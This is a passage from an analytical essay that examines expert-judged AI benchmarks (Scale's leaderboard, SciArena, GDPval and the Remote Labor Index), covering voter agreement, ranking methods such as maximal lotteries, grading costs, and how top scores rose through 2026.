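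Scale also has a commercial interest in the results, because it ranks the products of its part-owner and its customers. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta bought 49% of the company in non-voting shares in June 2025. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) adds that Scale's chairman is also Meta's chief AI officer, and that Meta is a customer. OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale at the time of the deal, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). But in December 2026, Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026) still listed OpenAI and Google among the labs whose models Scale helps to refine.

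The first published ranking gives no sign that Scale favoured Meta. Llama 4 Maverick, the only Meta model in it, had the second-lowest score of the 13 models. Scale has a less obvious interest in the finding that experts prefer different models, because it sells experts' preferences. According to Scale AI's website, its finance specialists' projects include ranking models by preference.

Scale promises not to sell or share data similar to the leaderboard's until 60 days after collecting it. A developer could still buy older votes cast by the same kind of user and train on them, so the rule delays tuning to the voters' tastes but doesn't prevent it. Scale also keeps the votes behind the rankings private, which makes them harder to exploit but prevents outsiders from repeating the profession test with controls for country and language.

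### SciArena's researchers

SciArena covered a narrower subject and had stricter requirements for voters. For its main data collection, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers in engineering, healthcare, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications, had used AI tools to search the literature, and took an hour of training. They cast 20,832 votes, about 200 per person. The voters were experts, but where the list of participants can be checked by field, they were mostly junior. All 42 in engineering were graduate students, most of them working on a PhD.

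A researcher asked a question about the scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise for drug development. The site searched for relevant papers and gave the same 30 extracts to two models, so the contest tested reading and synthesis, not search. Each model wrote an answer with citations. Another language model then removed the formatting so that headings and bullet points could not sway the vote. The researcher chose one answer, a tie or "both bad".

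Ties and "both bad" votes made up 11% of the total, compared with 30–40% in Tang and colleagues' Arena data. "Both bad" alone made up 3%, compared with about one in six of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied. The researchers who voted may have been more decisive because of their training, or because they had asked specific questions and cared about the answers.

There is some evidence that SciArena's expert voters read the citations. Zhao and colleagues had a language model check whether each cited paper supported the text, then estimated how citations affected the vote. Supporting citations helped an answer (a weight of 0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it by about as much (−0.154). On Search Arena, a public site for comparing AI search answers, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters there rewarded both almost equally. The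 two sites differ in their questions as well as their voters, but I find this a more convincing argument for expert voters than high agreement among them, because it identifies a specific mistake that lay voters make.

The reasons the researchers gave for their votes fit this. In Ai2's *SciArena* (2025), which the institute updated when it closed the site, they mentioned the quality of the references most often (23.4% of comments), ahead of completeness (19.1%) and answering the question directly (16.3%). Only 5% of comments mentioned factual accuracy, although a complaint about an invented reference could arguably count as either accuracy or reference quality.

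Ai2 also reports 3,919 votes from 1,693 users, which presumably covers only the public site and not the 102 recruits. The public votes got a lighter check, in which three of the paper's authors reviewed 133 of them and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They could see how each person had voted, which makes it easier to find a vote reasonable than if they had judged the answers blind.

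### How often the researchers agreed

To measure inter-rater agreement, Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a closely related field vote on the same pairs of answers for 100 questions from each of the four disciplines. They also asked the original voters to vote again after at least two weeks. The table gives the share of identical votes, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Discipline | Two researchers | Same researcher, two weeks later |
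|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 87% (0.82) | 91% (0.89) |
| Natural science | 82% (0.76) | 94% (0.91) |
| Engineering | 82% (0.75) | 93% (0.91) |
| Humanities and social science | 78% (0.70) | 96% (0.94) |
| Average | 82% (0.76) | 94% (0.91) |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues used a weighted version, which gives partial credit when two votes are close, such as a win and a tie. In the unweighted version, two people who pressed the four buttons at random, each button as often as voters pressed it overall, would agree about 40% of the time, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0.70.

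This is much better than Arena's 2024 check, where the match-ups were so lopsided that chance could explain most of the agreement. SciArena's pairs were mostly closer in strength. The best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested matched the researchers' choices only 65.1% of the time.

The two columns also help explain why researchers disagree. Researchers contradicted each other on 18% of the questions and themselves on 6%. If carelessness were the cause, the two rates would be about equal, so about two thirds of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences in what people want from an answer. However, some voters may have remembered their first vote, which would make them look more consistent than they were. The original voter had also asked the question, while the second researcher had to guess what it was for.

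OpenAI's o3 ranked first overall with 1151 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1126 and GPT-5 with 1123. By discipline, o3 led in natural science and engineering, Gemini 3 Pro in healthcare, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the humanities and social sciences. According to the paper's text, GPT-5 led in two of these disciplines, but that does not match the scores. These results do not establish that doctors and historians need different models, because Gemini 3 Pro had only 215 battles across all four disciplines. If about 50 of those were in healthcare, its margin of error there would be over 90 points, and it led o3 by nine.

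### What one ranking hides

Some differences between professions may still be real, and a single ranking can hide even large ones. Suppose equal numbers of engineers and lawyers vote on three models, A, B and C, and each pair of models gets the same number of votes.

| Match | Engineers | Lawyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80–20 | 40–60 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 65–35 | 65–35 | 65–35 |
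| C against A | 40–60 | 80–20 | 60–40 |

The engineers put A first, then B, then C. The lawyers put B first, then C, then A. Each group is consistent, but their combined votes favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. The Bradley-Terry model has to place all three on a single scale, and its best fit is about 1012 points for B, 1000 for A and 988 for C.

The engineers choose A over B four times out of five, and the lawyers choose C over A just as often, but someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the models are nearly equal and might pick the cheapest. The scores also predict that B would narrowly beat A, although A won 60% of the votes between them. Collecting a million more votes in the same proportions would shrink the confidence intervals without fixing either problem.

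### Maximal lotteries

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, discuss a voting rule that doesn't force the models onto one line. For each pair of models i and j, take the margin M(i, j), which is i's share of the votes minus j's. If A beats B 60–40, the margin is 0.2. A lottery gives each model i a probability p(i), and it is a maximal lottery if, for every model j,

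p(1) M(1, j) + p(2) M(2, j) + … ≥ 0

A model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least as often as it loses against any opponent. If one model beats every other head to head, it gets all the probability. If the results form a cycle, as in the example, the lottery spreads the probability over several models. Here A gets 43%, and B and C get 29% each. The rule also handles near-duplicates. If a developer enters a second copy of a model, the two copies share its probability and the other models keep theirs, whereas a copy can shift the scores in a Bradley-Terry ranking.

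The lottery still works from pooled votes, however, so it depends on how many people from each profession take part:

| Engineers' share of the votes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| 70% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As the share of engineers rises from 70% to 80%, C goes from being the lottery's most likely choice to having no chance, although nobody has changed their mind. At 80%, the lottery always picks A, even though lawyers prefer C to A four times out of five.

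Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which picks a model at random, using the probabilities that give the best result in the worst case. Its most cautious form protects every group, however small its share of the votes. In the example, it would pick A 43% of the time, B 20% and C 37%. Against any single model, a draw from this lottery would win at least 40% of the votes in both professions, compared with 20% among lawyers if everyone got A. The engineers, however, would be happier with A every time.

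When Khalaf and colleagues applied both rules to Arena votes, they had no data on voters' professions, so they grouped voters by the language of their prompts. The maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. For the five pairs of models that divided the groups most, two voters from different language groups had a 42–47% chance of coming from groups with opposite preferences. Because these pairs are the most extreme, they are weak evidence of how often groups disagree in general.

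Someone who wants to buy one subscription can treat the models with a positive probability as a shortlist. The lottery itself makes more sense for a service that has to answer everybody and doesn't know who is asking. A law firm knows its users are lawyers, so it would do better with a ranking based only on lawyers' votes, if there are enough of them. Showdown publishes rankings by profession, but legal professionals write fewer than one in 25 of its prompts about law, so it would take a long time to collect enough of their votes to rank models on legal questions.

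## GDPval, where professionals compare finished work from their own occupation

For GDPval, a benchmark released in September 2025, OpenAI addressed the shortage of expert votes by paying professionals for them. Graders from 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, compare an AI's deliverable with one that a professional in their own field made for the same task. The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader finds the AI's version better than the human's or just as good. Because the comparison is always with a professional's work, the score shows how a model compares with people, and it doesn't fall when a stronger model is added to the test.

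### Choosing the occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, health care and government. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. They used GPT-4o to classify every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency.

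OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists 44 occupations in nine sectors, with five in each sector except retail trade, which has four. The list includes software developers, lawyers, accountants and pharmacists, as well as concierges, order clerks and private detectives. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

The 60% rule includes some jobs that involve a lot of physical work. Registered nurses qualify, but GDPval can only test the part of nursing that produces a file, such as a care plan. A high score on those tasks would be weak evidence of an ability to look after patients.

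GDPval selected occupations by total pay, but its published results use five tasks from each, so concierges count as much as software developers. A win-or-tie rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that AI could do half of the $3 trillion worth of work.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields, and that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their rival benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. That makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but GDPval's wider selection is more useful for learning how AI does at ordinary office work.

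### Writing the tasks

OpenAI recruited the professionals through LinkedIn and similar sites and accepted about one applicant in ten. They needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Most were based in the United States, Britain or Canada. Pay started at $40 an hour.

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced for it. The *GDPval* conference poster (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) shows an example. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for booking accommodation for new members who are still buying or building a home there. The concierge gets one document with the steps and another with screenshots, and must turn them into a branded PDF that colleagues can use on screen or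 on paper.

The experts estimated that half of the public tasks would take a professional five hours or less and that the longest would take 100 hours. At least three people reviewed each task, including one from the occupation who checked that the task was typical of the job and that a colleague could do it with the files provided.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the results below come from those 220.

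### Comparing the work

Other professionals from the same occupation grade the work. They see the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then rank the deliverables and write down their reasons. A comparison took more than an hour on average, while one in Arena's 2024 check with Berkeley students took a few minutes.

OpenAI tested four of its own models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5) and three from competitors (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

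The models worked under different conditions. OpenAI ran its own models with web search and a tool for running code, but used competitors' models through their own apps, which handled files more reliably. For Claude, this included a new feature for creating files. The results therefore compare products, including their tools, more than the models alone.

### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half the tasks", which Patwardhan and colleagues corrected to "just under half" in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the paper's cost analysis, the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily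 as tasks got longer.

OpenAI wrote the rules, hired the graders and entered its own products, so it had an interest in the outcome. It still published a result in which a competitor won, which is somewhat reassuring.

The poster labels 50% the "parity line", but that is a little low for parity because a tie counts the same as a win for the AI. Suppose an AI's work is as good as the professionals' and one comparison in ten is a tie. The AI then wins 45% of comparisons and ties 10%, so its win-or-tie rate is 55%. A grader who picked "better", "as good as" or "worse" at random would give the AI a win or a tie two times out of three.

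Each professional deliverable is also the work of one person. If a second professional did all 220 tasks, graders would prefer the second version some of the time, and that rate would be a better benchmark for the AI than 50%.

### Why the models lost

Patwardhan and colleagues used a language model to sort the graders' written reasons into categories. The table adds up their subcategories and shows how often each kind of fault came up, as a percentage of all the model's deliverables.

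| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The most common problem was leaving out something requested. Gemini omitted a whole deliverable in 7.8% of cases and Grok in 6.0%, compared with less than 2% for Claude and GPT-5.

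These labels explain only a minority of the losses. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but its three figures add up to less than 15%. Patwardhan and colleagues left the label blank when a grader's reasons were unclear. In many of the other losses, the human's version may simply have been somewhat better. The low figures for factual errors depend on graders noticing the errors and mentioning them.

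The labels changed between the two versions of the paper. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems following instructions. In the later figures, Claude has the fewest such problems, and GPT-5 has more trouble with instructions than with formatting. In both versions, Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver what was requested, so that finding is more dependable than the ranking of GPT-5's faults.

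### How bad the losses were

In GDPval, a wrong diagnosis and a slightly dull slide deck each count as one loss. To find out how serious the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other professionals in the same occupation to rate its work.

The most common rating, at a little under half, was "acceptable but subpar", for work that someone could use although the human's was stronger. About 26% of the ratings were "bad", or not fit for use. About 3% were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as by insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In the other 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's after all.

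GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these figures suggest that up to 18% of its deliverables were unusable or worse, and up to 2% were catastrophic. In many of its other losses, GPT-5's work was acceptable but the professional's was better.

### How often the experts agreed

The 23% shows that professionals often disagree about which version is better. For inter-rater agreement in general, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number H, which is 1 if the grader prefers the AI's version, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For two graders of the same deliverable,

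agreement = average of 1 − |H1 − H2|

Two graders who give the same verdict have an agreement score of 1. A win and a tie score 0.5, and opposite verdicts score 0. If three graders give two wins and a tie, the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.67.

The experts' average was 70.8%, which includes full credit for identical verdicts and half credit for near misses. The half credit raises the score that graders would reach by guessing. If two graders each picked one of the three verdicts at random, there would be nine equally likely combinations. Three match, four are half a point apart, and two are opposite, so the average would be (3 + 4 × 0.5 + 0) / 9, or 56%.

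On that basis, the experts' agreement was only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect. If nobody chose a tie, 70.8% agreement would mean the three graders were unanimous on a little more than half of the deliverables and split two to one on the rest.

The 56% assumes that all three verdicts are equally common. If graders preferred the human's version 70% of the time and the AI's 20%, with 10% ties, two graders voting at random in those proportions would score 63%. This is probably one reason agreement was highest for the weakest models, which nearly always lost.

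SciArena's researchers reached an average weighted kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparable figure for GDPval would be about 0.34, or less if the verdicts were lopsided. SciArena's voters compared short answers without formatting, while GDPval's graders had to weigh complete files, in which one version might have better numbers and the other a clearer layout. Even careful, competent graders could easily disagree about which version to send to a client.

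The 23% comes from a separate check and supports the same conclusion. It may understate the disagreement, because the option was worded as disagreeing with the original grader, so the raters probably knew which version had won. Adding these reversals to GPT-5's wins would be wrong, because nobody rechecked the comparisons that GPT-5 had won, and some of those verdicts would presumably have changed too.

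### Nine votes on one task

Each model's 1,980 comparisons cover only 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task, so they provide less information than 1,980 independent comparisons would. If a task requires editing audio and the model can't open the file, it will probably lose all nine comparisons, and the last eight losses add very little information.

The standard error measures how far a percentage typically lands from its true value because of chance. For a win-or-tie rate p from n independent comparisons, it is

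standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the votes are independent, p = 0.476 and n = 1,980 give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If the nine votes on each task always agreed, there would be only 220 independent observations, and the standard error would be 3.4 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. For instance, it would be about 2.1 points if two votes on the same task had a correlation of 0.3.

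The difference affects whether one can conclude that Claude fell below 50%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. With the smaller standard error, Claude's interval runs from 45.4% to 49.8%, just below 50%. With the larger one, it runs from 41% to 54%, so Claude could have been on either side.

The uncertainty is much greater for single occupations. With five tasks, the standard error can be as high as 22 points, so a model that appears to match lawyers but not accountants may just have had easier legal tasks. A comparison between two models over all 220 tasks is more reliable than the standard errors suggest, because both are given the same hard tasks.

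More votes on the same tasks can't solve this problem. One vote on each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set would take a third fewer votes and lower the standard error to 1.4 points. Repeated votes still help measure how much graders disagree and how much a model's work varies between attempts.

### The latest scores

Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% is now far out of date. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 83.0%. The latest win-or-tie rates in OpenAI's launch announcements appear to be those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from 23 April:

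| Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI did not say in its GPT-5.5 announcement who or what graded the work. In September 2025 it had said that its AI grader was not reliable enough to replace the expert graders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes scores from OpenAI's public GDPval leaderboard, also describes the method as blind comparison by experts. Professionals therefore probably graded these models' work too, but neither source confirms this for these scores.

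The rise in scores since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between the top models could be. With 220 tasks, the standard error of an 84.9% score is between 0.8 and 2.4 points, and GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.9. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder questions and more accurate work, scored lower than GPT-5.5.

Some of the rise could come from training on this kind of task. The 220 requests have been public since September 2025, when OpenAI reported that it had successfully trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval. Such training may well make a model better at office work in general, but it would probably help most with tasks like GDPval's.

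OpenAI has since stopped featuring the win-or-tie rate in its launches. In July 2026, it instead listed GPT-5.6's score on GDPval-AA, a version in which an AI judge replaces the professionals. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval score at all.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggested that work from increasingly strong models could one day replace the human work as the baseline, so that scores would never reach a ceiling. The benchmark would still distinguish between the best models, but its score would no longer compare AI with people.

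OpenAI still uses GDPval in its research. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) linked gains on the benchmark to business use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34, across 19 kinds of department, between GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval and the growth in use of OpenAI's most advanced models. This is weak evidence that the graders' preferences predict what people find worth using. The correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in growth between departments, and with 19 departments, chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

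### What expert votes cost

A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues valued that time at $86, using the median wage for each occupation. For one model's 1,980 comparisons, this comes to:

1,980 × 109 minutes ≈ 3,600 hours

1,980 × $86 ≈ $170,000

At 3,600 hours, scoring a single model would take nearly two years of full-time work. This is an illustration, and OpenAI's actual cost may have been quite different. A grader who already knows the request and the files will need less time for the next deliverable, and graders could rank more than two deliverables at once. But experienced professionals often earn more than the median for their occupation, and at $100 an hour, 3,600 hours would cost $360,000. Recruitment, training and task writing would cost extra.

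Arena and Showdown don't pay their voters. At $86 per vote, the 1,000 votes Arena requires to list a model would cost $86,000, and the 9.24 million votes behind its text ranking would cost about $800 million. Public voting can therefore cover far more models and questions. But OpenAI paid for people from the occupation to read the files and spend an hour or more on each decision, which public voting doesn't provide at any scale.

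The price also affects how often anyone can repeat the test. AI companies now release new models every few weeks, and each one needs its own set of comparisons. This may have contributed to OpenAI's move to GDPval-AA, although OpenAI has not given that as a reason.

### How much time a good score saves

Reviewing takes time outside the benchmark too. On the raw figures, GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than the professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. But a professional who uses GPT-5 still has to check its work, and do the task over if the work isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total as

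time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

where w is the model's win rate. For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to a saving of 44 minutes, or 11%.

With GPT-5.5's 84.9% in the same formula and everything else unchanged, the total falls to about 175 minutes, less than half the time the professional would need alone. Checking would take 109 of those minutes, so at this level faster checking would save more time than a higher win rate.

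The formula is pessimistic in assuming that the professional discards everything that loses to a human's version. Nearly half of the ratings of GPT-5's losses were "acceptable but subpar", and a busy manager might well use such work or correct it in a few minutes. But the formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every serious mistake. A missing section or a wrong total is easier to spot next to a finished human version, which GDPval's graders had but someone who has handed the task to an AI doesn't.

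### How presentation affects experts

Experts also respond to how work looks. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on document formatting and slide layout, and had the highest win rate for every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much better presentation would help GPT-5. More than half of its PDFs contained black squares where a character had failed to display, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. They wrote a long prompt telling the model to avoid unusual characters, convert every page or slide to an image, check each image, and fix any cut-off or overlapping text. With this prompt, the model inspected its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell to 64%.

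GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points, nearly as much as the maximum gain of 6.1 points from raising its reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. Formatting may not explain the whole increase, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work against the instructions. In the same round of improvements, Patwardhan and colleagues let the model fetch web pages and used GPT-5 to choose the best of four attempts.

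Some of this effect is legitimate. A client can't use a slide with half the text missing, and making a document readable is part of a professional's job, which is a reason to leave formatting in. But a polished report with a wrong figure may beat a plain one with the right figure. One could measure this by giving graders the same content in plain and polished versions, plus a polished version with an error. The 5-point gain doesn't separate the two effects, so it is stronger evidence that presentation affects scores than that it fools experts.

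### Whether graders could recognise the AI

OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but did not change the style or content of the work, which left clues about which model had produced it. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader who had seen a few of GPT-5's PDFs could also have learned to recognise the black squares.

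Nobody knows whether recognizing the AI's work raised or lowered its scores. A grader who worries about losing work to AI may mark it down, while one impressed by its speed may be generous. Graders who suspect that an AI wrote a document might also look harder for invented facts, which would be sensible but would hold the AI to a stricter standard. A simple check would be to ask graders, after they vote, which version they think is the AI's. If the AI's win rate were the same among those who guessed right and those who guessed wrong, recognition would probably matter little.

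Arena voters can also recognise a model's style, but this can only lead them to favour one AI over another. GDPval graders compare an AI's work with that of someone in their own profession, so their opinion of AI in general could affect every model's score.

### Clear instructions and one attempt

GDPval's requests are clearer than many that people get at work. Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. The model receives all the necessary files at the start and submits its work once, without asking questions or revising a draft after feedback. OpenAI notes that a lawyer, for example, may need to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

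To test how much the instructions helped, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote shorter requests, on average 42% as long as the originals, that left out details such as where to find certain data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier set of tasks, so its win rates can't be compared directly with the main results. Professionals would probably do worse on vague requests too, but the experiment had no human control group, so we can't tell whether the human lead would grow.

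GDPval also excludes tasks that involve other people, private personal data, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Such tasks make up much of many jobs. For example, an accountant may spend an afternoon finding out why two departments report different figures before starting on the spreadsheet, and GDPval tests only the spreadsheet work.

### Rare disasters

Suppose two models both have a win-or-tie rate of 85%. When the first model loses, its work is slightly weaker than the professional's, but one in ten of the second model's losses would get a client sued. The two models have the same score, though any company would prefer the first.

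GPT-5's figures give a rough idea of what this could cost. A professional's work on an average task was worth $361, and GPT-5's cost less than a dollar, so a company that used GPT-5's work without checking it would save about $360 per task. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, or about 1.8% of all deliverables, the savings would disappear once the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000. Insulting a customer will usually cost less than that, but a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud could cost far more. The calculation also leaves out the cost of work that was bad but not catastrophic.

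The average also hides differences between occupations. A concierge's worst mistake usually does less harm than a pharmacist's, so the same win rate could justify using AI unchecked in one job but not the other. Five tasks per occupation are far too few to measure an error that occurs once in 50 deliverables. OpenAI published no severity ratings with GPT-5.5's score, so the rise to 84.9% doesn't show whether catastrophic errors have become rarer.

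## The Remote Labor Index, where evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work

In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. A GDPval grader, by contrast, can prefer the professional's version without saying whether the AI's was good enough to use. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI released the index in October 2025. They tested AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, and the best one produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that AI matched or beat professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons.

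### Projects that freelancers had already done

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly through Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, paid them an average of $41 per project for samples of past work, and rejected more than half of what they bought. Some projects came from work they found online and used with the creators' permission.

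Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the deliverable the freelancer made. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large (up to 450 hours and $22,500). The freelancers reported these figures, and some prices are estimates of a fair fee.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the most common. In one of the ten public projects, the client supplies a few pictures of some earbuds and asks for 3D models and five short animations that show off their features. The freelancer spent 60 hours on this project, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

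### Two questions for the evaluators

To judge acceptance, an evaluator reads the brief, looks through the human's deliverable and then the AI's, and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's version falls short of the human's, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It also has higher overall quality than the human's.

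The automation rate is the share of projects with the second or third verdict. It is a kind of win-or-tie rate that also requires that a client would accept the work. The human version sets the standard even where it is flawed, so evaluators should not mark the AI down for omitting a minor component that the human version also lacks.

Evaluators also compare two AI deliverables, with the human's beside them for reference. They judge which is closer to being acceptable and which has higher overall quality. If both are acceptable, the one with higher overall quality wins. Otherwise, the one closer to being acceptable wins. Mazeika and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to these results and to the comparisons with humans. They set the human score at 1000 and use the same scale as Arena.

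Mazeika and colleagues describe the evaluators as trained workers and subject experts. Three evaluators judge each deliverable independently and the majority decides, although in practice the third sometimes votes only if the first two disagree. When evaluators compare two AIs and cast one vote for each AI and one for a tie, the result counts as a tie.

Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to reach an acceptance verdict, with a limit of about 20. Three verdicts on each of the 240 projects would take about 137 hours, compared with the 3,600 that GDPval's procedure implies for one model. The verdicts were fast partly because evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw, and in 2025 such flaws were easy to find. For example, one agent made an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete,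 and 18% had corrupted files.

### How much the evaluators agreed

Evaluators agreed on whether to accept a deliverable 94.4% of the time. Almost all deliverables failed, so agreement this high could arise by chance. Two people who each accepted 2.9% of deliverables at random would agree just as often. But panels of three such people would pass fewer than one project per agent on average, and the real panels passed between two and six, so the evaluators seem to have recognised the same few pieces of good work.

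Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every pass. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no acceptable work that the evaluators had rejected. In a sample that small, the true share of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the top score at the time (2.5%), so the best agent's real pass rate could have been several points higher.

When evaluators compared two AIs, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random guessing, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Under GDPval's formula, their agreement is about 75%, slightly above the 70.8% among GDPval's experts.

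Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often on acceptance as AI work improved. This matters more now, because a panel that accepts 40% of projects has far more chances to disagree than one that accepts 2%. In July 2026, Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still listed the original agreement rate of 94.4%.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The top score rose slowly, then very fast. The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from Anthropic's published comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

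| Results from | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
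| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale AI publishes no confidence intervals for these rates. With 240 projects, Fable 5.2's 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points, so its lead is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the 2025 agents means very little, since four projects separated the best from the worst. Fable 5's score changed after publication. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, it was initially 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

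Part of the rise since 2025 comes from a better set-up. In the first round, agents that operated a desktop had an hour per project by default, and no agent spent more than $30. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. A second AI agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

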